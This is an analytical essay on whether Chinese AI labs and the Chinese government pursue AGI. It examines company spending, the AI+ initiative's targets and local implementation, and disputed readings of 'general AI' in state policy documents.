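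Zhipu is closer to DeepSeek and Moonshot because it has no older business to support it. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who once taught Yang, founded it in 2019, well before ChatGPT made such companies popular. Its slogan is about teaching machines to think like people. According to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, roughly seven times its revenue. Most of that revenue came from installing models on Chinese clients' own computers. At the summit, Zhipu took a fairly practical line, saying that chat was reaching its limits and that the company had moved towards programming and agents.

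Zhipu's share price shows how hard it would now be for such a company to stop developing frontier models. Its revenue in 2025 was only $106 million, but the stock market at times valued it at more than $127 billion. When Moonshot launched K3, Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days, Fortune (2026) reported. Investors clearly valued Zhipu for being near the frontier, so it would have to keep training large models to satisfy them even if Tang lost all interest in AGI.

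Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. In June 2026 Yao said that his "personal goal" was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Tencent must have known of this goal when it hired him, but he described it as his own. In the same talk he said that the way forward in China was smaller models that perform basic tasks more consistently. In January he had said that Tencent would use its strength in consumer apps to build models that understand each user's situation, which is a sensible plan for the owner of WeChat and does not require AGI.

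ByteDance made a similar hire in February 2025, when Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead research at ByteDance's AI unit, Seed. Chinese media had reported a month earlier that ByteDance was setting up a group within Seed, called Seed Edge, for AGI research too long-term to fit the normal cycle of model releases. The group was to have its own compute and longer periods between performance reviews. If the reports are right, this is better evidence of an AGI goal than Alibaba's much larger budget, because ByteDance would be setting aside scarce chips for work not tied to a product. The group's share of ByteDance's compute is unclear, though, and the company still depends on advertising and online shopping for its revenue.

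Baidu, China's main search company, is more sceptical than the others, at least about when AGI will arrive. Its chief executive, Robin Li, predicted that AGI would not arrive before 2034, at a time when Elon Musk was forecasting 2026. In 2024 Li also urged the industry to compete over applications instead of models. Baidu trains its own large models, called Ernie, but someone with Li's views has little reason to sacrifice current income for AGI.

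| Company | Stated goal | Meaning of AGI | Main income | Costly evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI before revenue | AI that can do almost everything people can | Paid access to its models | Turned investors away in 2025 and neglected its app |
| Moonshot | AGI and products, both as ends | AI that does many human tasks, perhaps better | Subscriptions and paid access, much of it abroad | Cut advertising and abandoned K1 |
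| Zhipu | Machines that think like people | No clear threshold | Installing models for Chinese clients; more recently, coding tools | Research spending about seven times revenue in 2024 |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence, with AGI on the way | More than 80% of human capabilities | Online shopping and cloud services | 380 billion yuan of infrastructure, useful without AGI |
| ByteDance | Long-term AGI research in one group | No clear threshold | Advertising and online shopping | Separate compute for Seed Edge, as reported |
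| Tencent | A long-term AGI organisation (Yao's personal goal) | No clear threshold | Games, advertising and payments | Hiring Yao |
| Baidu | AGI, but not before 2034 | No clear threshold | Search advertising | Little |

### "Smart enough to do human work"

The statements in the table come from executives, usually speaking on stage. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society talked to people across the industry at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In his account in the collection *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he reports that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", with no suggestion that the machine would be conscious or godlike. They also treat it as one long-term goal among several.

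Graylin thinks this difference in framing may cause misunderstandings between Chinese practitioners and some participants in the American debate. That may be true of Americans who expect a single decisive moment, but the definition itself is not unusual. OpenAI's charter has for years defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is also a standard based on jobs. A machine that could do human work in general would transform any economy, even if its makers described it in modest terms.

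His summary warrants some caution. He also reports that DeepSeek regards multimodality as a prerequisite for AGI, but Liang had told investors two months earlier that it was a useful component for products. People within a lab disagree with each other, and a conference visitor may hear from any of them. The description of AGI as one goal among several fits Moonshot and Tencent very well but fits DeepSeek badly.

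The definition helps explain why these companies see so little conflict between AGI and products. If AGI means doing human work, then an agent that can do an afternoon of bookkeeping is a small part of AGI that the company can sell now. A lab can build office agents for years without anyone, perhaps including its own managers, having to decide whether it is pursuing AGI or applications.

Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua, thinks most Chinese AI companies work on applications. This is compatible with Graylin's account because China has thousands of AI companies, nearly all of which build on models that somebody else trained, and Graylin was describing the few that train their own. Even those are becoming fewer. He recalls more than 100 models on the exhibition floor in 2025 and found far fewer a year later.

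### How many labs mean it

Training a huge model does not prove that a company is aiming for AGI. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has trained one with 1.6 trillion parameters. A better test is what each company would cut if its leaders stopped believing in AGI.

If these companies gave up the goal of AGI, Alibaba would probably keep building data centres, and Baidu would carry on much as before. Tencent might lose Yao, but its plans for consumer apps would survive. ByteDance could close Seed Edge without most of its users noticing. DeepSeek would have to change a great deal, since a company that cared mainly about revenue would charge more, try harder to attract users and give its researchers much less freedom.

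Moonshot's motives are harder to judge. In 2024 it could have given up on AGI and remained a popular chatbot company, which is what it largely was. In 2026 it earns its money from strong models, so Yang would have built something like K3 even if he cared only about revenue. Zhipu's motives are hard to judge for the same reason, and it is also under pressure because its share price collapses when a rival does better. Now that frontier models are a good business for Chinese start-ups, the start-ups' spending is weaker evidence of their motives than it was when investors doubted that such models would ever make money.

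On this evidence, DeepSeek is the only lab where the AGI goal clearly determines spending. The goal very likely shapes Moonshot's spending too, alongside a commercial goal that Yang has never hidden. Zhipu may be a third such lab, and one small part of ByteDance, a very large company, seems to share the goal. These are two to four organisations out of thousands, but they include the makers of K3 and GLM-5.2, the Chinese models that foreign developers were comparing with the best American ones in the summer of 2026.

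## What the AI+ initiative orders and how it is carried out

The AI+ opinions bind officials, not companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot still have good reason to care about them, because the officials who carry them out control subsidies, government purchases and a large part of Chinese industry.

### The State Council's text

The State Council (2025) chose six fields for AI+: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's wellbeing, governance and global cooperation. Nearly all of its instructions are about using AI. It tells officials to bring AI into factories at every stage from design to service, help farmers with smart machinery and crop breeding, and use AI in government paperwork and public tenders. They are also told to encourage people to buy AI phones and robots, and to encourage companies to develop companionship apps. The science section comes closest to the labs' interests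 because the State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries, but AI in that section is mostly a tool for other sciences.

The penetration rate of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and so on" should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The 2035 target has no number, but China should by then have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society. The State Council's Chinese original uses the same term (应用普及率) for the 2027 and 2030 measures, although the English translation from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030.

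The State Council attached the 70% target only to devices and agents. It also wants "deep integration" of AI with the six fields by 2027, and American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay on Chinese industrial policy, mistakenly treats the 70% as a target for that integration. The State Council's examples of smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, home devices and wearables, so China could get much of the way to 90% as people replace their old phones. An NDRC official expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026, according to 人民網's *中国のAI関連産業、今年の成長率は30％超の見通し* (2026), a report on the Japanese site of the People's Daily.

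The State Council did not explain how to combine phones and software agents in one percentage, or whether to count people, households or companies. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati calls the targets aspirational and says they work as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. That seems right, since nobody could show that an official had missed a target for an undefined rate.

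Model research comes after the six fields, in a part on supporting capabilities such as data, chips and skilled people. The State Council wants more basic theory, work on several technical paths at once, new model architectures, cheaper ways to train and run models, and better tests of what models can do. It set no target or deadline for any of this. Analysts disagree about whether such passages amount to an AGI goal, but in practice the passages permit this research more than they require it. A lab with an unusual architecture could quote them when it asks for help.

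The NDRC has since given research more prominence. In July 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation and high-technology department, listed five lines of work for the years to 2030, with breakthroughs in models, compute and data first and applications second, 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) reported. In November, according to Yicai, Wang said the government would use practical applications to drive technical innovation. The two statements are compatible, but under the second, users decide which innovations are worth having, and a user such as a factory manager may ask for fewer defects but is unlikely to ask for continual learning.

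### From Beijing to the provinces

Ministries turn the opinions into plans for each sector. CSET has translated one for energy and the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, which covers schools and universities. Other plans cover manufacturing, transport and recycling. In November the NDRC promised more detailed plans for key industries and a guide that sorts AI's uses by type, Xinhua reported.

Provinces then write their own versions. In December 2025, Chongqing, a south-western city with the rank of a province, set targets that went beyond the national ones. Its AI+ action plan aims for a penetration rate above 70% by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and above 80% by 2027. Its longer plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), returns to the national figure of 90% for 2030 and adds that the core industries of the intelligent economy should be worth more than 250 billion yuan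 by then. Promising a higher rate carries little risk for a city when nobody has defined the rate. The money target is riskier for Chongqing's leaders because their superiors can compare it with company accounts.

Local leaders compete like this because of how the Party judges them. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, Graylin and colleagues heard that regional leaders are accountable for jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. A programme to modernise local factories can help with all of these. A frontier lab helps with innovation, but it employs relatively few people and may pay little tax for years. Promotion also depends on visible achievements within an official's term, according to American Affairs. An official who supports a long research project may move to another province before it produces results.

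The initiative's effect on jobs is awkward for the government, because factories often buy AI to employ fewer people. The State Council told officials to use AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to steer innovation towards fields that create employment. The NDRC's first priorities are mining, work at heights and disaster relief. These are sensible places to start for officials who answer for both innovation and stability, because few people will protest if a robot inspects a mine shaft.

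Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and five times as much for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry, according to American Affairs. The source for those figures dates from July 2024, so AI+ strengthened a preference for industrial applications that at least one city already had.

Cities also give companies compute vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing time. An ordinary voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing refunds 40% of the cost if the chips are Chinese and 30% if they are foreign. A lab can use vouchers to train models, but even Hangzhou's largest is tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Yang Zhilin thought AGI would cost. A voucher of that size would help a small company much more if it wanted to adapt somebody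 else's model for use in hospitals.

Procurement probably matters more, because it can create a market. The State Council told officials to make full use of government purchasing but set no quotas. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes stronger measures for hardware, with procurement mandates and informal guidance pushing state-linked data centres towards Chinese chips and guaranteeing a minimum level of demand for them. Local governments also offer start-ups office space and some compute. Graylin heard that firms often value access to city and provincial leaders most of all.

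A well-known weakness of the system is that local governments copy one another. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. A month later the State Council told every province to carry out AI+ and advised them to adapt it to local conditions. Local officials may pay more attention to the order than to the advice. Many local governments are also short of cash, as Arcesati points out, so they may prefer cheap demonstrations to expensive changes in how factories work.

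### Manufacturing, from directive to factory

Manufacturing has the most detailed plan. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the ministry issued jointly with seven other bodies, including the NDRC and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, turns the State Council's general instructions into things that officials can count. By 2027 the ministries want:

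- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, and specialised models for every industry;
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents;
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets;
- 500 typical uses that other companies can copy;
- 1,000 benchmark companies.

An appendix covers each industry in turn. Steelmakers should get shared datasets and models that monitor critical equipment, adjust the process, predict the quality of the steel and trace defects to their cause. For cement, the ministries want models that control the kiln and predict the strength of the clinker, the material that mills grind into cement. These plans are unusually specific for a national policy, and very little in them requires a model with human-level abilities.

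Under the plan, teams of experts visit companies and industrial parks, and assessors grade manufacturers on their progress in adopting AI. Local governments can offer "model vouchers" as well as compute vouchers. State-owned companies should go first and provide "scenarios", which are specific tasks on which suppliers can test their systems. By July the NDRC was pushing them to open more than 1,000 scenarios, according to 人民網. A supplier that gets its inspection system to work in a state steel mill can then show private mills that it works.

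National AI application pilot bases are supposed to lower the cost of pilot testing, the stage between a working prototype and normal production. Each base provides compute, models, data and draft standards that a whole industry can share. The NDRC counted more than 30 bases in July, and the figure was still "more than 30" in December. Xinhua describes one that the industrial internet company Inspur Yunzhou is building in Jinan, in eastern China. It deals with software for product design, production control and business management, which manufacturers find hard to upgrade and often fits industrial conditions badly. The base is meant to test 20 demonstration uses and produce a method that others can copy. If it works, a manufacturer could buy tested software instead of hiring its own AI engineers.

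Officials also grade "smart factories" in tiers, so companies can compete for titles and officials can report how many have earned them. China had more than 10,000 at the "advanced" level by November, according to 人民網's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026). In August, MIIT officials counted 504 at the higher "excellent" level, CCTV reported. Factories in a still higher tier use AI in more than 70% of their business processes, according to the state newspaper 经济日报.

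### What the results measure

Xinhua reported the NDRC's figure of over 80% in December 2026, but Wang had already given it on 7 July, when People's Daily Online carried it. Neither report defined it. The only other official figure for the year that comes close is for factories the government picked out as the best.

| Official figure | What it covers | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | "Overall penetration" of AI in key industries, undefined | Given in July 2026 and again in December |
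| Over 70% | Business processes with AI in top-tier smart factories | Third quarter of 2026 |
| 34.2% | Key uses in larger manufacturers | First half of 2026 |
| Just over 30% | Larger manufacturers that use AI | August 2026 |
| 10.6% | Larger manufacturers that have changed their business with large models | Third quarter of 2026 |

The 80% figure might be the share of industries, or of industry segments, in which at least one firm uses AI. It can't be the share of companies using AI if only about 30% of larger manufacturers use it at all, unless the key industries are mostly outside manufacturing or the NDRC counts only a select group of firms.

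The choice of unit can greatly change the measured rate of AI penetration. If a country has 100 steel companies with 50 processes each, and 80 of the companies have each installed one AI camera to look for surface defects, penetration is 80% by company and 1.6% by process. Both figures would be correct, so a press officer could report the higher one.

The NDRC's 80% figure is for AI in key industries, while the State Council's 70% target for 2027 is for devices and agents, so the 80% does not show that China has beaten the target early.

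Even if officials don't explain how they calculate a rate, it can show whether AI is spreading, as long as they calculate it the same way every year. It can't show how much of the spread is due to AI+. MIIT said the share of manufacturers using AI had risen to just over 30% since the previous five-year plan began in 2021, so some of those companies started using AI years before the initiative. A rate above 80% also can't rise much further, even if companies come to use AI far better than they do now.

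A penetration rate also can't show whether AI makes companies more productive, which is what the government wants AI to do. Arcesati suggests looking at productivity per worker in each industry. Some of the NDRC's simpler figures are more informative than its rate. In November it reported that more than 8,000 local clinics were connected to online services in which AI reads medical scans. An outsider could in principle check this figure and ask whether the clinics found more disease.

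### Why the government puts use first

In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) says Beijing wants the spread of AI to raise productivity as economic growth slows and the population ages. With fewer people of working age, the economy can keep growing only if each worker produces more. Even officials who don't believe in AGI have reason to want AI that cuts waste in existing steel mills, because it could begin to help within a few years.

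China's approach to industrial upgrading also favours applying AI. Arcesati explains that Xi wants to keep steel, chemicals and mining while China also builds robots and advanced chips, whereas governments often let old industries shrink as new ones grow. As wages rise, old industries must become more efficient to survive. China also has an unusually complete range of industries, which gives AI suppliers many places to try their products.

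The shortage of advanced chips is a more doubtful explanation for China's focus on deployment. Luong leaves open whether China prefers deployment or has merely adapted to necessity. The dates suggest the preference came first, since the State Council was already encouraging the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare and transport in 2017, five years before the United States restricted chip exports. The shortage may have strengthened that preference, because a small model for checking welds needs far less compute than a frontier model. But deployment on a national scale also uses a lot of chips. Wang said in July that Chinese users were already running hundreds of trillions of tokens through AI models every day.

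American Affairs suggests that the state may also sincerely believe that AI is like electricity, and that the countries that find the most uses for it will gain the most, even if others invented it. This is quite plausible as long as Chinese companies can get models close to the best ones, which the labs' open-weight releases have so far made easy. It would be less plausible if a foreign lab built something far more capable and kept it to itself. The policy therefore depends to some extent on labs like DeepSeek and Moonshot staying near the frontier, though the State Council set no target for this.

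### What deployment gives the labs, and what it takes

In principle AI+ should be very good for the labs, since the government is telling thousands of organisations to use what they make. According to Luong, the state also subsidises API access to models and the purchase of model licences, because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay.

So far AI+ does not seem to have brought the labs much money. Graylin and colleagues describe Moonshot's reliance on foreign customers for growth as typical of the labs. Open weights are probably part of the reason, since a service company can download a DeepSeek model, install it in a factory and charge for the work without paying DeepSeek. Zhipu partly avoids this problem by installing models for clients itself.

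Data could be a more lasting benefit. Luong describes a loop in which cheap open models spread through factories, warehouses and robots, which then produce data that developers can use to improve the models. An MIIT programme encourages this by having companies organise their production data for training. Chinese companies may also now record data as an asset on their balance sheets. The argument is strong for robots, because data from physical experience is scarce and developers cannot download it from the internet.

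The case for AI+ deployments as a source of training data is weaker for the labs that want AGI. Temperature readings from a cement kiln will improve a model of cement kilns, but they seem unlikely to help Liang Wenfeng with continual learning. Records of agents attempting long office tasks, including their mistakes, would be much more useful to him. The factory or the installer may also keep the data, particularly once it counts as an asset.

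Deployment can divert a lab from research. When a client wants a model to work with its old database, the engineers who can do this are often the ones who could be improving the next model. Manufacturers also want different models from those AGI labs want to build. MIIT officials are looking for lightweight, low-cost systems that are easy to install, and a manufacturer has little use for a model with trillions of parameters if a small one finds the same defects. A lab that followed this demand would gradually move more of its people to small models and customer service. Local subsidies encourage the same shift, since Hangzhou pays much more for an industrial product than for an open model.

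MIIT's plan would remove some of this pressure. The ministries want specialist service companies, telecoms operators and the technology arms of state-owned firms to do much of the work of adapting and installing models. If they do it well, a few labs could supply general models and let these companies fit them to specific uses, such as running cement kilns. The labs would have more time for research, but the installers would be well placed to keep most of the revenue.

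How much AI+ influences a lab therefore depends on the lab's other sources of money. Moonshot has foreign customers, and DeepSeek has API sales and investors, so neither needs to seek industrial customers such as steel mills. A lab with weaker models and mostly Chinese clients has less choice. Moonshot could also have less choice if foreign governments blocked its models or if the Chinese government stopped it from selling them abroad.

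## Whether Chinese state documents make AGI a goal

Central documents rarely contain the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. Analysts who disagree about whether Beijing has made AGI a goal mostly argue over the same few passages, some only a dozen characters long. The exact wording therefore matters, as does what officials did afterwards.

### Where the phrase appears

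| Date | Source | Wording | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 (translation disputed) | High, but one item in a long research list |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | "development of artificial general intelligence" | Top leadership, in a short summary |
| May 2023 | Beijing city government's measures | 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI" | One city |
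| April 2025 | Shanghai notice on "New Generation AGI Innovation" | Names five subfields of AGI | One city's economic commission |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan, chapter on computing power, algorithms and data | 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "exploring pathways towards general AI" | National plan approved by the NPC |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan, list of brain-science tasks | 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" | The same plan, but without the word "artificial" |

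The 2017 wording is the hardest to interpret. It comes at the end of an entry on big data, in a list of basic theories to research. Johnson (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, translates it as data-driven "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) has "common AI data models and theories". Johnson's "mathematical" is correct, because 数学 means mathematics, not data. The bigger disagreement is over what 通用 ("general") describes. Chinese grammar allows the phrase to mean either mathematical models of general AI or general mathematical models for AI.

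The second reading seems more likely. The rest of the entry is about methods, such as how to make decisions with incomplete information, and a nearby entry calls for "common" computing models for swarm intelligence. The State Council set a more ambitious goal in a passage that doesn't contain the phrase, where it wanted systems combining people and machines whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

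The Politburo's 2023 wording is clearer because "general AI" is the subject and can't be read as an adjective. ChinaTalk looked at what the bureaucracy did next and found that MIIT made general AI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. That was a very small response if MIIT's officials thought the Politburo had asked for human-level AI.

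Beijing's measures were more thorough. The city wanted open training datasets, platforms for evaluating general AI, and research on embodied and brain-inspired systems as "new paths". It also wanted general AI used in medicine, finance, city government and self-driving cars. Shanghai's five subfields were embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. In Johnson's translation, the title of Shanghai's document refers to a "new generation" of AGI. This wording suggests that the term may not mean human-level AI, since nobody had built a first generation of it.

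### What "explore" and "general" mean in the five-year plan

The clause on general AI in the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) has twelve characters and at least four English versions. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates it as "exploring pathways towards general AI". *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, has "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The newsletter AI Safety in China uses "AGI" in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), and Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, uses "general-purpose AI".

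The preposition also matters, because a path *towards* general AI implies that nobody has it yet, while a development path *for* general AI could just be a way to improve the chatbots that companies already sell.

Other passages in the plan give Costigan's translation a little support, because they use 通用 as the opposite of 专用, "special-purpose". The planners want both fault-tolerant 通用 quantum computers and scalable 专用 ones, and 通用 there does not imply human-level intelligence. In the sentence right after the one on general AI, they call for 通用 large models to develop alongside 专用 models for particular industries.

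But the same sentence also gives a reason to doubt that general AI means general-purpose large models. Those models already exist, and planners simply want companies to develop them and put them to use. If general AI meant the same thing, nobody would need to explore how to reach it. The planners probably had something beyond today's models in mind, although the clause doesn't specify how far beyond, or whether it would match human abilities.

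"Exploring" is a cautious verb by the standards of the plan. For AI's industrial applications, planners want China to seize the commanding heights (制高点). For chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, they promise "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs". That list does not include general AI or AI models of any kind. Trivium China suggests that "exploring" reflects doubt about whether scaling up current models is the only way to more general AI, or reluctance to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Both explanations are plausible. If the first is right, the verb is weak evidence of how much the leadership cares about general AI, because leaders can be unsure how to reach it and still want it.

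The line about a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" uses a stronger verb, "build", but analysts have mostly ignored it. It appears in the entry on brain science, after new treatments for brain diseases. The separate entry on AI covers chips, software, model architecture, algorithms and safety, but not general intelligence. Brain-inspired computing, which tries to copy how the brain works, was already in the 2017 plan. It is a different research tradition from the large language models that DeepSeek and Moonshot build, so a project to build a brain-inspired system would probably fund scientists in universities and state institutes before it funded either company. Planners also commonly use "build" in these lists, for example for a quantum communication network.

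### Which mention came first

Writers disagree about when AGI entered Chinese policy. Trivium China calls the 2026 clause the first explicit reference in a major national policy document. AI Safety in China calls it the first since the Politburo briefly mentioned AGI in 2023. ChinaTalk describes that mention as the first time top leaders used the term. Johnson dates AGI's entry to 2017 and quotes the phrase from that year's plan, but this is hard to reconcile with Johnson's statement that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI.

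Most of the disagreement disappears if one separates where the characters appear from how they are used. They appeared in a State Council plan in 2017, probably to describe mathematical models. By 2020 two ministries and the city of Beijing were backing an institute with the phrase in its name. In April 2023 the Politburo became the first top-level body to treat general AI as a subject in its own right, but it did so in a meeting summary, not a policy document. The plan approved in March 2026 is the first major national policy document to do so. Trivium's claim is therefore right if the 2017 item was about mathematics, and wrong if Johnson translated it correctly.

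A first mention in a five-year plan may not mean much, since fashionable terms can evidently get in quickly. Trivium points out that planners also included AI agents, which had become popular only a few months earlier.

### The case that AGI is already central

Johnson argues that AGI has steadily gained prominence in official documents, moving from a distant research prospect in 2017 to an explicit goal by 2025. Two speeches Xi Jinping gave at Politburo study sessions are important to this argument. In October 2018, Xi urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he told the Politburo to seize the initiative and win the advantage in AI (占领先机、赢得优势). He also wanted China to control its own AI hardware and basic software.

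Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018 and calls the 2025 speech a tacit endorsement. The 2018 call for breakthroughs also repeats the State Council's 2017 plan almost word for word, so it is weak evidence of new thinking by Xi.

The larger problem is that Johnson reads "frontier" as if it always included AGI. In 2018 the frontier of AI also included face recognition and self-driving cars, and a leader who wanted China to be first in those would have said much the same things. Xi may also have had AGI in mind, but the speeches can't show that he did.

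Johnson treats "general" in a similar way. The State Council wrote in 2017 that it wanted AI with strong "generalization capabilities", and he takes this to make generalisable intelligence a core research target. In machine learning, however, generalisation is a model's ability to handle examples that were not in its training data, which even a spam filter needs. In June 2025 MIIT told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models" in manufacturing. Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, but a general large model is an existing kind of product. He also links the AI+ targets to AGI, although the numerical targets are for the spread of devices and agents.

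His evidence about institutions is much better. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with backing from the city, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education, in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its founder and director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer-vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities.

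The institute explicitly aims for human-like intelligence, so the reference to AGI is not just a matter of translation, and it had state support two years before ChatGPT. Part of the Chinese state has clearly paid for AGI research. This falls well short of making AGI a national priority, because governments fund many institutes with grand aims, and one institute's goals do not commit the planning agency or the Politburo. In 2024, the Chinese Academy of Sciences added a centre for AGI software that also studies uses in scientific computing and industry.

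William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, the Georgetown analysts who insist that the Chinese phrase means AGI, also describe a state-backed effort in Wuhan. It aims to embed AI in the city's industry, commerce and administration, where it can learn from the real world as well as from text. They see this embodied approach as an alternative route to AGI. If they are right, deployment could itself be AGI research, and AI+ would matter far more to AGI than its targets suggest. But a city that wanted only better factories and closer supervision of its residents would install much of the same technology. To tell which aim Wuhan is serving, one would need to know whether researchers use what the systems learn there to build more general ones.

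Other local programmes are weaker evidence that AGI is a state goal. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and in December 2023 it co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 teams. Some winners could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects to Anhui. Inner Mongolia held its own contest, the Tongzhi Cup, in a city known for its data centres, with over 120 companies taking part. Both were competitions in *applying* general AI. Anhui officials seem to have used "general AI" to mean large models and the companies that build on them, and presumably did not expect the competition to produce human-level AI.

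Johnson argues more broadly that the Party treats frontier research and deployment as two pillars of one strategy. Deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China technology that foreigners cannot withhold. This is a fair description of the documents, which nearly always mention the two together. It also corrects the assumption that a government interested in applications such as smart factories can't also be interested in frontier research.

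If deployment counts as part of an AGI strategy, the argument becomes very hard to test. A subsidy for AI in a cement works would support it as much as a giant training cluster would, and it is not clear what Beijing could do that would count against it.

### The case that it is not

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. They also saw no sign of major investment like that of the Manhattan Project. By their account, most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods promising but probably inadequate.

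Their strongest argument is that when Zhipu and DeepSeek released models matching leading Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption even harder. If the leadership had wanted an AGI programme, the labs' success would have been an obvious occasion to announce one.

The advisers' views are less clear. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who runs the state-backed Pengcheng Lab and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the field was moving from "weak AI to strong AI", as ChinaTalk reported. Strong AI is an older term often used for AGI. Gao is only one adviser, but he has had access to Xi that most of the others probably lack. Advisers who thought AGI was decades away may well have changed their minds since 2025.

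ChinaTalk's essay is a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that after the 2017 plan, the government spent about $300 million on an AI "megaproject" that ended up funding dozens of small research projects. The sceptic also quotes Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of the Party's science and technology commission, as promising that China would not "blindly follow trends". The believer replies that Ding was being diplomatic and did not want to alarm the Americans. The believer may be right, so the quotation is nearly useless as evidence. The megaproject is better evidence because it shows how officials divided up the money, though they did so years before ChatGPT.

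Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers compete mainly over efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical things. Moonshot, for example, has trained a model to run with numbers stored in four bits, which saves memory and computing. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have released a phone whose assistant can operate other apps by itself. Chan also thinks Chinese developers talk less than Americans do about AGI as a turning point in history, though he names Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu as exceptions.

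Of Chan's three races, efficiency is almost no evidence either way about AGI, because a lab short of chips will work on it whatever its goal is, as DeepSeek did in pursuit of AGI. Adoption and physical integration are better evidence of the state's priorities, because officials have chosen to promote them. AI+ funds adoption, and the five-year plan makes embodied AI a target industry. But Beijing's 2023 measures counted embodied systems among the new paths to general AI, so support for them may also serve AGI. Chan thinks China's approach comes partly from policy and partly from necessity. If he is right about necessity, some of these priorities could change once China has more chips.

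### Whether Kimi K3 proves the sceptics wrong

In 2026 The Wire China also published a reply to such readings. Its author cited Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had shocked people who thought Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier. The author blamed this mistake on analysts who took Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is possible and close.

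This is right about the labs. State policy was a poor guide to what the best private labs would do. Moonshot, for example, did not settle for the small industrial models that the AI+ opinions might have led readers to expect.

Moonshot's K3 is also weak evidence of what the state intends. It would be strong evidence if officials had ordered it, paid for most of it or given Moonshot chips that other companies wanted. But Moonshot's known money comes mostly from foreign customers and private investors. The release coincided with the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* called the timing "seemingly coordinated". If officials did help to pick the date, that would show they were glad to have the model, but not that they had asked for it.

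K3 is better evidence of government tolerance. The Chinese government has many ways to obstruct a company that spends scarce chips on work the government considers useless, and it has let Moonshot continue. However, this tolerance costs the state very little as long as others fund the work.

The main sceptical arguments mostly still hold after the release. Chan had already described Chinese companies as rushing to build world-class models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claims about the state concerned national targets and investment, and a private company's model doesn't contradict them. Their headline claim that *China* is not racing to AGI is now harder to defend, because readers can reasonably take "China" to include Moonshot.

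### What silence in public documents shows

The sceptics rely heavily on how rarely state documents mention general AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told DigiChina that the five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. AI Safety in China counted 30 mentions, presumably by a different method. The plan mentions general AI only once, or twice if the brain-inspired system is included, and the 2026 work report doesn't mention it at all.

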